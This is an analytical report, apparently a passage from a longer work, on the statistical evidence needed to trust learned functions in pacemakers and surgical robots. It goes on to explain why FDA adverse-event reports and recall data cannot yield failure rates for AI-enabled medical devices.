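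A maker can require the component to be 99% sure, rather than 90%, before it reports a heartbeat. The component will then withhold fewer needed pulses but send more unneeded ones. This is better for a patient with no rhythm of their own, who has hardly any natural beats for a pulse to interfere with. It may be worse for a patient who needs pacing for only a few minutes a week. A single accuracy figure for all patients would not show this difference, so the maker should report both errors separately for the two groups.

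Backup pacing limits the damage from a withheld pulse. The simplest version would send a pulse every three seconds regardless of the model's output. No patient would then have a long pause because of the model, but someone whose heart was beating normally would receive 28,800 unneeded pulses a day. To avoid this, the backup needs to detect whether the heart is beating. If it relies on the same electrical signal as the model, the same noise may cause errors in both. Pacemakers already switch to fixed-rate pacing when signals arrive faster than a heart could beat, which works against steady interference from a power tool, for example, but not against a damaged lead that produces one false signal a second. The movement sensor suggested earlier would be a better check.

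### The exposure needed and the size of trials

Suppose the target is at most 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 patient-years, counting as dangerous any pause of more than five seconds that the learned function causes. To show with 95% confidence that the function meets this target, the maker needs about 300,000 patient-years without such a failure. Trials of cardiac implants are much smaller. AtaCor Medical's current trial of a new type of ICD, intended to support a PMA, will enrol up to 280 patients and follow them for at least six months (Hodson, 2026, *AtaCor Medical Enrolls First Patient in ALARION-EV Pivotal Trial*).

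| Exposure | Patient-years | 95% upper bound if no dangerous failure occurs |
|---|---|---|
| The Jewel trial | 47 | 1 in 16 patient-years |
| 280 patients for six months, as in AtaCor's trial | 140 | 1 in 47 |
| 900 patients for one year, as in the HeartLogic study | 900 | 1 in 300 |
| 10,000 patients for three years | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 patients for three years | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

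A trial of AtaCor's size would have to run for more than 1,000 years to reach the target. Following all 17,974 patients in the SignalHF study for five years would have produced about 90,000 patient-years, less than a third of what the maker needs.

Even these figures are optimistic, because some patient-years provide less evidence than others. If a patient's own heartbeat takes over when the pacemaker withholds a pulse, no long pause follows. Suppose one patient in five has no reliable rhythm of their own. Then only 60,000 of the 300,000 patient-years are ones in which a wrong decision would reliably show up as a pause, and the bound for these most vulnerable patients is about 1 in 20,000.

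Someone also has to notice the failure, and the pacemaker's own log is not enough for that, because a recording that the model has wrongly labelled "heartbeat" looks like normal operation there. An external monitor would be an independent check, but patients wear one only briefly. When Abbott compared its atrial fibrillation software with an external monitor, it had usable data from 135 patients for up to seven days each, or at most 2.6 patient-years in total.

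The maker could gather exposure more safely through shadow deployment inside ordinary pacemakers. The existing rule would control the pacing, so no patient would depend on the new function. The new function would record what it would have done, and the pacemaker would store the signal whenever the two disagreed. With 100,000 patients, this would take three years. Shadow deployment would use some battery and memory, and it would miss cases in which the rule and the new function made the same mistake. But it seems the most realistic way to collect evidence on this scale before giving the function control.

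With 10,000 patients the test would take 30 years, and the maker would have to leave the model and the sensing hardware unchanged throughout. Rome and colleagues found an average of 2.6 supplements per approval each year, excluding manufacturing changes. At that rate, there would be about 78 changes before the test ended.

Payment rules can help collect data after approval. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, has covered leadless pacemakers since 2017 on the condition that studies keep collecting evidence, and CMS's *Leadless Pacemakers* lists the studies it has approved for this purpose. With a similar condition for a learned pacemaker function, studies could include far more patients than a premarket trial, although those patients would already depend on the function.

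### A narrower claim

A maker with a trial of a few hundred patients could still support a useful claim if it tested the model and the backup against separate targets. Suppose the model, without the backup, may cause at most one long pause per 100 patient-years. Showing this takes about 300 patient-years without a failure, or 600 patients followed for six months. To meet the overall target, the backup may then miss at most 1 in 1,000 of those errors, so the maker would need to show that the backup catches about 3,000 in a row.

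The trial will supply at most three such errors, so nearly all of the 3,000 would have to come from elsewhere. The maker could collect noisy recordings from damaged leads, select those on which the model fails, and replay them to a pacemaker on a bench together with signals from the movement sensor. If all the recordings came from two kinds of damaged lead, the maker would know very little about a third kind. Until someone has done this work, the evidence supports a claim of 1 long pause in 100 patient-years before counting the backup, whose benefit is unmeasured.

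Changing the design would help more than enlarging the trial. The maker could allow the learned function to add pulses but never to withhold one. The ordinary rule would run as before, but when it was about to withhold a pulse because of a detected signal, the device would deliver the pulse anyway if the model classified that signal as noise. The model could then never cause a pause that the ordinary pacemaker would have prevented. An engineer could verify that from a few lines of conventional code, without 300,000 patient-years of testing.

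Unneeded pulses would remain, and the maker would need a separate target for them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 mistimed pulse in 100,000 sets off a dangerous rhythm. The function could then add one mistimed pulse per patient-year and stay within 1 dangerous rhythm in 100,000 patient-years. A trial of 140 patient-years could measure that rate of mistimed pulses reasonably well, provided the errors did not all come from a handful of patients. The assumed risk of 1 in 100,000 per mistimed pulse would need separate evidence, and it would be higher in some patients, such as those who have just had a heart attack.

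A function that can only add pulses cannot reduce unnecessary pacing, which can weaken some hearts over the years. It would still address the problem that justified the learned component, which is that pacemakers can mistake noise for a heartbeat. The maker would claim that, in patients like those in the trial, the function causes no additional pauses and sends no more than a stated number of unneeded pulses a year. A trial of ordinary size could support that claim.

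## Judging the evidence for a learned surgical robot function

In some ways a learned function in a surgical robot is easier to assess than one in a pacemaker. The robot's function runs for minutes instead of years, a surgeon is in the room, and surgeons make serious errors often enough for a trial to count them. But robots in which a learned component both chooses and makes cuts in soft tissue still seem to exist only in laboratories, and their published experiments are far too small to show a low failure rate.

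### What the robot decides by itself

The five levels of surgical autonomy differ in how much of the deciding and acting passes from the surgeon to the robot.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The surgeon controls every movement, and the robot may steady or limit it | Da Vinci |
| 2 | The surgeon sets up a task, and the robot carries it out | Drilling bone to the surgeon's settings |
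| 3 | The robot plans a task, and the surgeon approves the plan and watches | A few cleared robots |
| 4 | The robot plans and performs most of a procedure under supervision | Laboratory work |
| 5 | The robot operates without a human | None |

The share of FDA-cleared robots at each level comes from a systematic review by Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), who screened 37,981 FDA records up to December 2023. They found 49 surgical robots, so the 6% at Level 3 is three robots. The FDA recognized two of the 49 as using machine learning, though manufacturers marketed more of them as using it. By December 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. That count may be based on a different definition of a robot, so it doesn't show how many have been authorized since the review.

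According to the FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a robotically assisted device is "not actually a robot" because it needs direct human control.

Autonomy and machine learning are separate properties. A Level 3 robot can run entirely on written rules, while a Level 1 robot can have a learned component that labels anatomy on the screen. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), by an FDA official, gives two recent examples of authorized systems that use machine learning to recognise and track surgical instruments in the camera image. Moon Surgical's Maestro moves the camera by itself to keep a chosen instrument centred in the picture. Covidien's software marks on the screen where an instrument went out of view but does not move the camera.

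Maestro moves the camera without waiting for a command, but its errors are fairly easy to recover from. If the model follows the wrong instrument, the view shifts, and the surgeon can stop and bring the camera back. The main danger is an instrument that is still cutting or burning while out of sight. If a similar model steered the scalpel, the same mistake could sever an artery before anyone reacted. An assessor should ask what the learned component can move, as well as the robot's level of autonomy.

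### What the FDA asks for

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what makers of robotically assisted surgical devices should submit before selling them. The insurer Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) describes it as apparently the first formal guidance on the subject from the FDA's device centre. A hospital in Sacramento had used a robot for a hip replacement in 1992. According to *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026), the 50-page draft covers topics including system stability, latency, control of the instruments' motion and position, software, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training.

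Latency is the delay between a movement of the surgeon's hand and the matching movement of the instrument. At 20 mm a second, an instrument with a delay of 0.1 seconds travels 2 mm further than the surgeon intended. An engineer can measure the delay thousands of times a day on a bench, so a maker can show with high confidence that it rarely exceeds a stated limit. A learned component's choice of where to cut is much harder to test this way because the right choice depends on the patient's anatomy.

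The draft covers systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots and those whose console is outside the operating room, though the FDA notes that some of its recommendations may be relevant to them. A robot that plans and makes a cut while a surgeon watches could fall on either side, because it is under supervision but most people would also call it autonomous. Its maker would be wise to ask the FDA early how it will treat the device. Agler warns that adding autonomy can turn a Class II device into one that requires premarket approval.

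In a 2025 white paper, SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, argues that the device classes suit products with fixed functions but fit poorly with systems whose autonomy varies. That description is fair, but Agler's warning suggests that the FDA can at least move a robot to a stricter class when its functions change.

Surgical robots have reached the market on evidence suited to machines that a surgeon controls. The da Vinci instruments that let surgeons feel how hard they are pushing were supported by bench tests and no clinical data, according to Innolitics' *da Vinci Force Feedback Instruments*. For Hominis, a hysterectomy robot the FDA authorized through De Novo classification in 2021, Innolitics' *Hominis Surgical System* lists bench tests of motion accuracy and latency, along with studies on sheep and cadavers. In its authorization, the FDA also described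 30 operations on patients, all of which surgeons completed without switching to another method. That result is compatible with surgeons having to switch in nearly 1 operation in 10.

Special controls for other robots specify what the maker has to measure. Innolitics (2024) reproduces the controls for MIRA, a small robot from Virtual Incision, which require tests of motion accuracy, instrument reliability and tissue heating. For robots built into an operating table, the controls in Innolitics (2023) require the rate of device-related adverse events and the rate of *conversions*, in which the surgeon stops using the robot and finishes by another method. The conversion rate would be particularly useful for a learned function because it includes cases where the surgeon stepped in before anyone was hurt.

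AdvaMed, the manufacturers' trade association, asked the FDA in November 2026 to make the draft guidance more risk-based and less prescriptive, according to Targeted News Service. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups also want narrower cybersecurity requirements and answers to questions about animal tests and simulation. Under a more risk-based approach, the FDA could sensibly ask for less evidence about a new grip for a surgeon-controlled instrument and, by the same logic, should ask for more about a learned function that acts.

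The FDA held a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. The FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) gives the purpose as learning about users' experience and exchanging ideas that could help the agency evaluate benefits and risks. Medmarc lists terminology, technical considerations and future policy among the topics. The FDA was therefore still gathering views on how to judge these robots and had not yet issued guidance written for them.

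Researchers have no agreed tests to offer the FDA either. *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (Wachs, 2026) reports on a December 2025 meeting in Indianapolis, where surgeons, engineers and funding-agency officials saw critical gaps in data, standard evaluation methods and regulatory routes. They expected autonomy in medicine to arrive in small steps, with people still involved.

### Eight gallbladders

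The best-known experiment on a learned surgical robot tested the Surgical Robot Transformer-Hierarchy (SRT-H), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported in 2025. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that SRT-H learned from videos of surgeons and then performed a sequence of 17 tasks on gallbladders outside the body, including identifying ducts and arteries, placing clips and cutting tissue. It succeeded on all eight gallbladders, and it also coped when the researchers changed its starting position and the appearance of the tissue.

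SRT-H consists of two learned models. The upper one processes the camera image and generates short instructions in words, such as "place the next clip". The lower one converts each instruction into movements of the robot's arms. When a movement goes wrong, the upper model can generate a corrective instruction. The researchers call this "step-level autonomy" because the robot performed only the clipping and cutting step of a gallbladder removal.

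This is a remarkable engineering result, since earlier robots mostly automated single, simple tasks. As evidence about reliability, it is very weak. With no failures in eight procedures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.31,$$

or 31% per procedure. A robot that failed on 3 gallbladders in every 10 would still get through eight in a row about 6% of the time.

A maker could try to improve the figure by counting tasks instead of procedures. Eight procedures with 17 tasks each make 136 successful tasks, which gives an upper bound of about 2.2% on the failure rate per task. But an operation needs all 17 tasks to succeed, and if each has a 2.2% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is again 31%. Counting tasks therefore adds no evidence. It also assumes that the tasks are independent, although one badly placed clip can make the next cut harder.

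The 31% bound applies only to gallbladders like those in the experiment. Living tissue bleeds and moves, and anatomy varies between patients. If severe inflammation obscures the ducts in 1 patient in 10 and the test included no such gallbladder, further successes on healthy tissue could not bring the bound for all patients below 10%.

The corrections could be more informative than the successes. If the upper model had to correct the lower one several times in each operation, the final score of eight out of eight would leave out dozens of small errors. An assessor should ask how many corrections there were, what prompted them and whether any came late. Both models learned from the same kind of demonstrations, so an unfamiliar situation might cause both to make errors at the same time.

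### Eight kidney tumours

Another Johns Hopkins team has since tested a robot on a harder kind of cutting. In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026) built a robot that removes a tumour from a model kidney while leaving the rest of the organ. The models were hydrogel copies based on scans of real patients. The robot had to take out each tumour with a 6 mm layer of healthy tissue around it, because cancer cells at the cut surface mean some tumour may remain in the patient.

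The difficulty is that the tumour disappears from view. As the robot cuts beneath it and pulls it aside, the surrounding tissue covers it, and the kidney no longer has the shape it had in the scan. The researchers dealt with this by simulating the operation on each kidney in advance and training a neural network on the simulated views. The network learned to work out the full three-dimensional anatomy from the part of the surface that a depth camera can see. During the operation, the robot repeats a cycle:

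1. The depth camera captures the exposed surface of the kidney.
2. The network estimates where the tumour, its margin and the healthy tissue now lie.
3. The planning software updates the path of the next cut.
4. A person checks the plan.
5. One arm pulls the tissue aside with a vacuum gripper, and the other cuts.

The robot removed eight tumours in a row with 77 cuts and left no tumour at the cut surface. The margin differed from the planned 6 mm by an average of 1.6 mm. In a separate check against CT scans of 16 partly cut kidneys, the network's estimate of the tumour's centre was off by an average of 2.1 mm.

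Surgeons leave cancer cells at the cut surface in about 5.5% of these operations, according to a figure that Kilmer and colleagues cite. A surgeon with that rate would have a 64% chance of eight clean results in a row, so the robot's eight clean results alone don't show that it is better, even if hydrogel were as difficult as a real kidney. The measured margins are more useful. An average error of 1.6 mm leaves more than 4 mm to spare, which suggests that none of the eight succeeded only narrowly. But eight kidneys are too few to show how often an unusual tumour would produce an error of 6 mm.

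People also checked the robot's plans during these operations. An assessor would want to know how many plans they changed or rejected, since each rejected plan could have led to a failure if the robot had worked alone.

### How many operations a claim needs

The amount of testing depends heavily on what the maker wants to claim.

| Claim about the robot | Operations needed without a failure, 95% confidence |
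|---|---|
| It fails in fewer than 31 operations in 100 | 8 |
| It leaves tumour behind less often than surgeons do (5.5%) | 53 |
| It fails seriously in fewer than 1 operation in 100 | 299 |
| It fails seriously in fewer than 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| It fails seriously in fewer than 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

An experimenter would have to repeat the gallbladder study about 3,750 times to reach 30,000 procedures. A hundred hospital robots, each performing five operations every working day, would perform that many in about three months. According to MedDeviceGuide's industry guide *Robotic Surgery Devices*, surgeons performed more than 3.1 million da Vinci procedures in 2025, or 30,000 about every three and a half days.

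Shadow deployment during those operations could test a learned function before it controls anything. This works well for recognising anatomy, but less well for a long sequence of cuts, because the tissue changes with each cut the surgeon makes. Experts would also have to review the disagreements, because a cut that differs from the surgeon's is not always wrong.

A maker may not need 30,000 operations. Surgeons leave tumour behind in 5.5% of operations, so a robot that did so in 3% would spare many patients further treatment, even though engineers would consider 3% a terrible failure rate. Researchers could compare the two fairly by randomly assigning patients to the robot or to surgeons. If the robot's true rate were half the surgeons', they would need about 800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is large for a surgical trial but feasible.

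The trial would have to count every serious harm, however, because a robot can fail in ways that surgeons rarely do. A robot that leaves less tumour behind might also, once in 500 operations, misidentify a major blood vessel as tissue it should cut. With 800 patients in the robot's group, there is a 20% chance that the trial would include no such error. It therefore makes sense to judge common complications against surgeons' rates, and to set a much stricter absolute limit for catastrophic errors that a competent surgeon would almost never make.

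The comparison is different again for patients who cannot reach a surgeon. Medmarc reports that the US health research agency ARPA-H is offering up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including robots that would treat strokes from inside the blood vessels. If the alternative is no treatment for a disabling stroke, a robot with a fairly high failure rate could still leave patients better off. But it might have to work without an expert present to catch its errors.

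### Whether a surgeon can step in

Makers of supervised robots can argue that the 1 in 10,000 target applies to the robot and surgeon together. On that reading, if the surgeon stops nine in ten dangerous failures, the robot could fail dangerously in 1 operation in 1,000 and still meet the target. Senior surgeons already supervise trainees in much this way. Unlike a trainee, a robot can wait indefinitely for approval and doesn't get tired.

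The first difficulty is that a machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it, which Agler lists among the risks of autonomy. Suppose the surgeon needs one second to notice a wrong movement and press the stop button. In that time, a blade moving at 10 mm a second will travel 10 mm, more than the 6 mm margin around the kidney tumour. At 1 mm a second it will travel only 1 mm, but the cutting will take ten times as long, which matters because surgeons often clamp the kidney's blood supply during this operation.

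It is better for the robot to stop before each irreversible step. In the gallbladder procedure, a surgeon can often remove a misplaced clip but cannot reverse a cut through a duct. If the robot paused before cutting the duct and again before cutting the artery, the surgeon could concentrate on two decisions instead of reacting to a moving blade.

Pausing helps only if the surgeon can tell that the plan is wrong. When surrounding tissue hides a kidney tumour, the surgeon's most detailed picture of it is the reconstruction from the same network that produced the plan. If the network puts the tumour 8 mm too far to the left, both the picture and the proposed cut will look sensible. Ultrasound could provide an independent check, but Kilmer and colleagues explain that repeating it during deep cutting is often impractical. It interrupts the operation while the kidney has no blood flow, and the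 cuts can open air gaps that spoil the image. A cut into the tumour may then go unnoticed until a pathologist examines the tissue hours or days later.

Keeping the surgeon attentive is also a problem. A surgeon who supervises 200 operations a year with a robot that fails once in 1,000 will see a failure about once every five years. In between, the surgeon may come to over-trust the robot and lose awareness of what it is doing, as can also happen with closed-loop devices. Surgeons' skills may fade too, since Nordqvist notes that robots may first take over the routine steps on which surgeons train.

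A maker can measure how well surgeons catch errors instead of assuming it. In a realistic simulator, researchers could insert wrong plans among many correct ones and record which wrong plans the surgeons stop. If the surgeons catch all 29 of 29 wrong plans, the maker can claim with 95% confidence that surgeons catch at least nine in ten. The 29 wrong plans should be spread across many surgeons who do not know when to expect an error, and they should resemble the robot's real errors.

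Such a test, together with 3,000 operations in which the robot makes no dangerous error, could support a combined rate of about 1 in 10,000 with roughly 90% confidence, so the maker would not need 30,000 operations. If the maker counted only injuries in those 3,000 operations, it would count the surgeons' catches twice, and the claimed rate could be ten times too low.

A surgeon can supervise a robot's decisions in a way that no one can supervise a pacemaker's. Supervised operations can also supply much of the evidence for giving the robot more independence later. A maker could start with a function that asks for approval before every cut, and log each rejection, takeover and emergency stop. Some of these would reflect only the surgeon's caution, so independent surgeons would need to review the video. After 3,000 operations, the maker would have an error rate measured on real patients, each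 protected by a supervising surgeon.

### The TruDi reports

TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, shows how hard it is to measure a device's failure rate once it is in use. The surgeon, not a robot, holds the instruments, and TruDi displays their position inside the patient's head. Surgeons need this information because the carotid arteries, eyes and brain lie close to the sinuses and are often out of sight.

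In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi, which had been on sale for about three years. A Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), compared the reports the FDA received before and after the change.

| | Before machine learning | After machine learning |
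|---|---|---|
| Period | About three years | About four years, to late 2025 |
| Reports to the FDA | 7 malfunctions and 1 injury | At least 100 malfunctions and adverse events |
| People injured, according to the reports | 1 | At least 10 |
| Number of operations | Not in the reports | Not in the reports |

Most of the later injuries allegedly happened after the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked through one patient's nose. In another case a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

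Both stroke patients are suing in Texas. One suit alleges that the product was arguably safer before the software change. The other alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology to reach the market sooner. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and TruDi or its AI. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and both cases were ongoing in February 2026.

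Reports rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25, but calculating a failure rate requires the number of operations as well as the number of failures. Reports per operation would have stayed about the same if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after the change, and roughly tripled if they used it three times as often.

Even a tripling of failure reports might come from changes in reporting. Suppose hospitals once reported 1 problem in 30 and later reported 1 in 10, perhaps because news of the first injuries made them more alert. Reports would then triple without any change in the device. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and it probably never hears about many failures. The true failure rate could therefore be lower or much higher than the rate calculated from reports.

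The reports also don't show which part of the system failed. The machine learning in TruDi identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Showing an instrument's position is a separate task that requires aligning a scan from before the operation with the patient's head. Poor alignment can make the instrument appear in the wrong place even if no learned component is involved. Sinus surgery also carries a small risk of these injuries without any navigation system.

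The two strokes are not independent evidence, either, because the same surgeon performed both operations, in June 2022 and May 2023. The cause could have been the device, the way that surgeon's team set it up, the surgical technique or chance. The surgeon was also a consultant for Acclarent and received more than $550,000 from the company between 2014 and 2024, at least $135,000 of it connected with TruDi.

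Integra is right that a report shows only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong. But that is little reassurance when TruDi is a navigation system and most of the injury reports describe wrong navigation. A lawyer for one of the patients told a judge that the surgeon's records gave no sign that the surgeon knew the carotid artery was near. If that is accurate, the surgeon had no independent way to notice the error, like someone approving a cut around a tumour they cannot see.

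The 80% goal, if it existed, would also need to specify what the percentage measured. Labelling 80% of anatomical structures correctly could be dangerous if surgeons relied on every label, but fairly harmless if the software offered only a rough first sketch that they corrected before the operation. An assessor would ask for the definition and the test results, then for the number of operations performed with each version of the software. The system's logs could show whether the learned functions were switched on during each injury and how well the scan matched the patient's head. With those records, the maker could calculate the failure rate before and after the change and check whether the learned component contributed to the difference.

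## Tracking failures after a device reaches patients

TruDi's failure rate is unknown partly because nobody has published the number of operations surgeons performed with it. The number of uses is also missing for nearly every other device on the US market. The public can see a large collection of incident reports in MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), an FDA database. According to RAPS, manufacturers submit more than 95% of the reports.

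A manufacturer must file a report when it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again. It normally has 30 days, or five working days if the danger requires urgent action. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Individual doctors and patients can choose whether to report.

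### How a failure gets lost

Software in an emergency department might read head scans and move any scan with suspected bleeding to the top of the radiologist's list. If it misses a bleed, the scan could wait three hours in the ordinary queue, and the patient could suffer permanent damage.

The radiologist who eventually finds the bleed may not notice that the software failed to flag it, because an unflagged scan looks like any other. Even if the radiologist notices, someone has to connect the delay to the damage, which the bleed might have caused anyway, and someone has to report it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pools surveys in which about 45% of health professionals had encountered an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. Results varied widely between surveys, so these figures are rough.

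The manufacturer may also decide that nothing malfunctioned. If the FDA cleared the software with a sensitivity of 90%, it is expected to miss one bleed in ten. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. A model that gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease hasn't clearly made an error, since one in five patients with that estimate should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are far too high. That error shows up only across the whole group, while the reporting system takes in one event at a time.

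Even a report that reaches the FDA may not mention the software. The person filing it chooses a code for the problem, and many codes describe the effect but not the cause. openFDA, the agency's public data service, shows 9,388 uses of the code "Computer Software Problem" between May and September 2026, against 161,618 for incorrect or imprecise readings and 16,051 for insufficient information. It also shows 7,577 for "Over-Sensing", the code for a heart device that detects signals it should ignore. If a learned component in a pacemaker mistook noise for heartbeats, its failures could easily be reported under that code, along with those of ordinary pacemakers with damaged leads.

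Reports often omit other details. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports on AI-enabled devices from 2010 to 2023. None gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date, compared with 22% of reports on devices in general. MAUDE has fields for the model and lot number but no separate field for the software version, so a reader often can't tell whether a failure happened before or after an update.

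Some reports also wrongly attribute a problem to the device. Two of the 943 reports recorded deaths, and in both cases the family had told the manufacturer of a glucose meter about a death with no sign that the meter was involved. In another case, a false negative attributed to heart-scan software turned out to be a human analyst's mistake. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which more than 80% of reported events involved missing or faulty input data. The model may have worked as designed in those cases, but the patient still got a wrong output or none.

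Manufacturers can sometimes combine many events in one summary report. The FDA said in 2019 that it had ended its main programme for such reports, but it kept granting exemptions that it never made public, according to Kenner's *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (2026). Kenner cites a *BMJ* study that found that 57% of summary reports identified no device or use problem. Another 11% wrongly gave the number of events as one, which hid nearly 12,000 events.

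Adverse event reports on the riskiest devices are the most likely to arrive late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* puts the share of late reports at 22.4% for Class III devices, which include pacemakers, and 6.9% for Class I devices.

### Reports without a count of uses

In an investigation that Tuoi Tre News republished in February 2026, Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 on devices from the FDA's list of 1,357 AI-enabled products. At least 115 of the reports (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The true share could be much higher, given how the people filing reports choose codes and how little detail they provide, but it could also be lower, since "software" includes ordinary code as well as learned components.

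Neither number is a failure rate. The table treats all 1,401 reports as dangerous failures and shows how much the rate depends on two quantities that nobody has counted.

| Total uses of all the devices | Rate if every failure led to a report | Rate if 1 failure in 100 did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 71 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 710,000 | 1 in 7,100 |

The highest rate in the table is 10,000 times the lowest. Comparing devices by their number of reports is no better. In Babic and colleagues' data, a system for identifying microbes and a glucose meter accounted for 594 of the 943 reports, perhaps because their manufacturers were unusually conscientious about reporting. A platform that relays patients' alarms to hospital staff had only two reports, but in both the emergency alert never reached the person it was meant for.

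FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* states that the data are not meant for evaluating rates, tracking how they change or comparing devices. In March 2026 the FDA launched a new system, AEMS, which was due to replace MAUDE by the end of May and publish reports in real time. Real-time publication should help people spot clusters sooner, but AEMS reports are also unverified, and the FDA warns that they cannot establish rates either.

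Reports can still be a good reason to investigate. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data, but declined to explain each case fully. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the 16 reports described real misses, and they can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many recordings the monitors analysed.

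Researchers can sometimes substitute another figure for the number of times a device was used. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer* combines MAUDE reports with the manufacturer's yearly US sales of a gel that protects the rectum during radiotherapy. Sales work reasonably well here because each patient normally receives the gel once. They would be a poor measure of how often a learned function in a surgical camera is used, because one hospital might use it ten times a day and another might never switch it on.

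### What recalls add

A recall is a manufacturer's correction or removal of a product that violates FDA rules. For software, the correction may be an update. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, counts 3,934 recalls between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, all of them voluntary. According to ProPublica, the FDA has used its power to force a device recall only four times, most recently in 1992. A recall usually depends on the manufacturer recognising the problem and deciding to act.

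Three studies have examined recalls of AI-enabled devices:

| Study | Devices | Recalls | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 903, to August 2024 | 43 devices recalled (4.8%) | Half of the recalls came within 458 days of authorization |
| Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* | 950, to November 2024 | 60 devices (6.3%), 182 recall events | 43% of recall events came within a year of clearance |
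| Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* | 878, to March 2024 | 162 recalls | Software design caused 42% of recalls |

Ren and colleagues compared recall rates for devices with and without a clinical performance study. Manufacturers recalled 17 of the 218 devices without a study (7.8%) and 13 of the 505 with one (2.6%). The recall rate was 7.2% among 180 devices for which it was unclear from public documents whether there had been a study.

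This raw comparison may be misleading as support for requiring clinical studies, because a difference in the kinds of device could explain part of the gap. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of software-only devices. After adjusting for this and other factors, Ren and colleagues estimated that missing study information multiplied the recall rate by 1.39. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true factor with 95% probability under their model, ran from 0.84 to 3.52. The data are therefore compatible with no effect and with a threefold increase. Ren and colleagues reported an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the factor was above 1.

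Their method may also have made the effect look smaller than it is. With only 43 recalled devices and more than 30 possible factors, they used a model that shrinks weak effects towards zero. Lee and colleagues used a simpler model and found that a device without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.7. An effect of about twofold would fit both results. Neither model accounted for how often hospitals used each device. Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors push these companies to launch too soon, but large companies probably also have more customers to discover faults.

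Two of the six implants in the Ren study had recalls. With so few devices, the true proportion could be anywhere from 4% to 78%, so these figures do not support a claim about learned components in implants.

Recalls of AI-enabled devices cluster early, even after allowing for how recent most of the devices are. A device that the FDA cleared in 2023 could not have had a recall in its third year by the time Lee and colleagues collected their data, but their survival curve corrects for this. On that curve, 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, then about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. This pattern suggests that ordinary use soon exposes some faults that premarket testing missed.

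Chen and colleagues attribute only 7% of recalls of other 510(k) devices to software design, compared with the 42% for AI-enabled devices. Much of the difference is unsurprising, because products that are mainly software have little hardware that can fail. The software design category doesn't distinguish a badly trained model from a bug in the code that displays its results. Manufacturers were still investigating another 23% of the recalls.

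The absence of reports is not a reliable sign that no recall is coming. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found no matching report in MAUDE or in the European safety notices they searched. Some manufacturers may have discovered the problem in their own tests, and the search may have missed reports that used a different product name.

Recall rates also measure the share of products recalled, so they don't show how often each product fails in use. A recalled product might have failed once in a million uses, while another that fails once in 500 stays on sale because nobody has noticed.

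### Monitoring that could measure a rate

The emergency department with the head-scan software already has most of what it needs to measure a failure rate. The software could log every scan it receives, including those it rejects, which would give the number of uses. A radiologist eventually reads each scan, so the hospital could compare the software's output with the radiologist's final report and find missed bleeds even when nobody complained.

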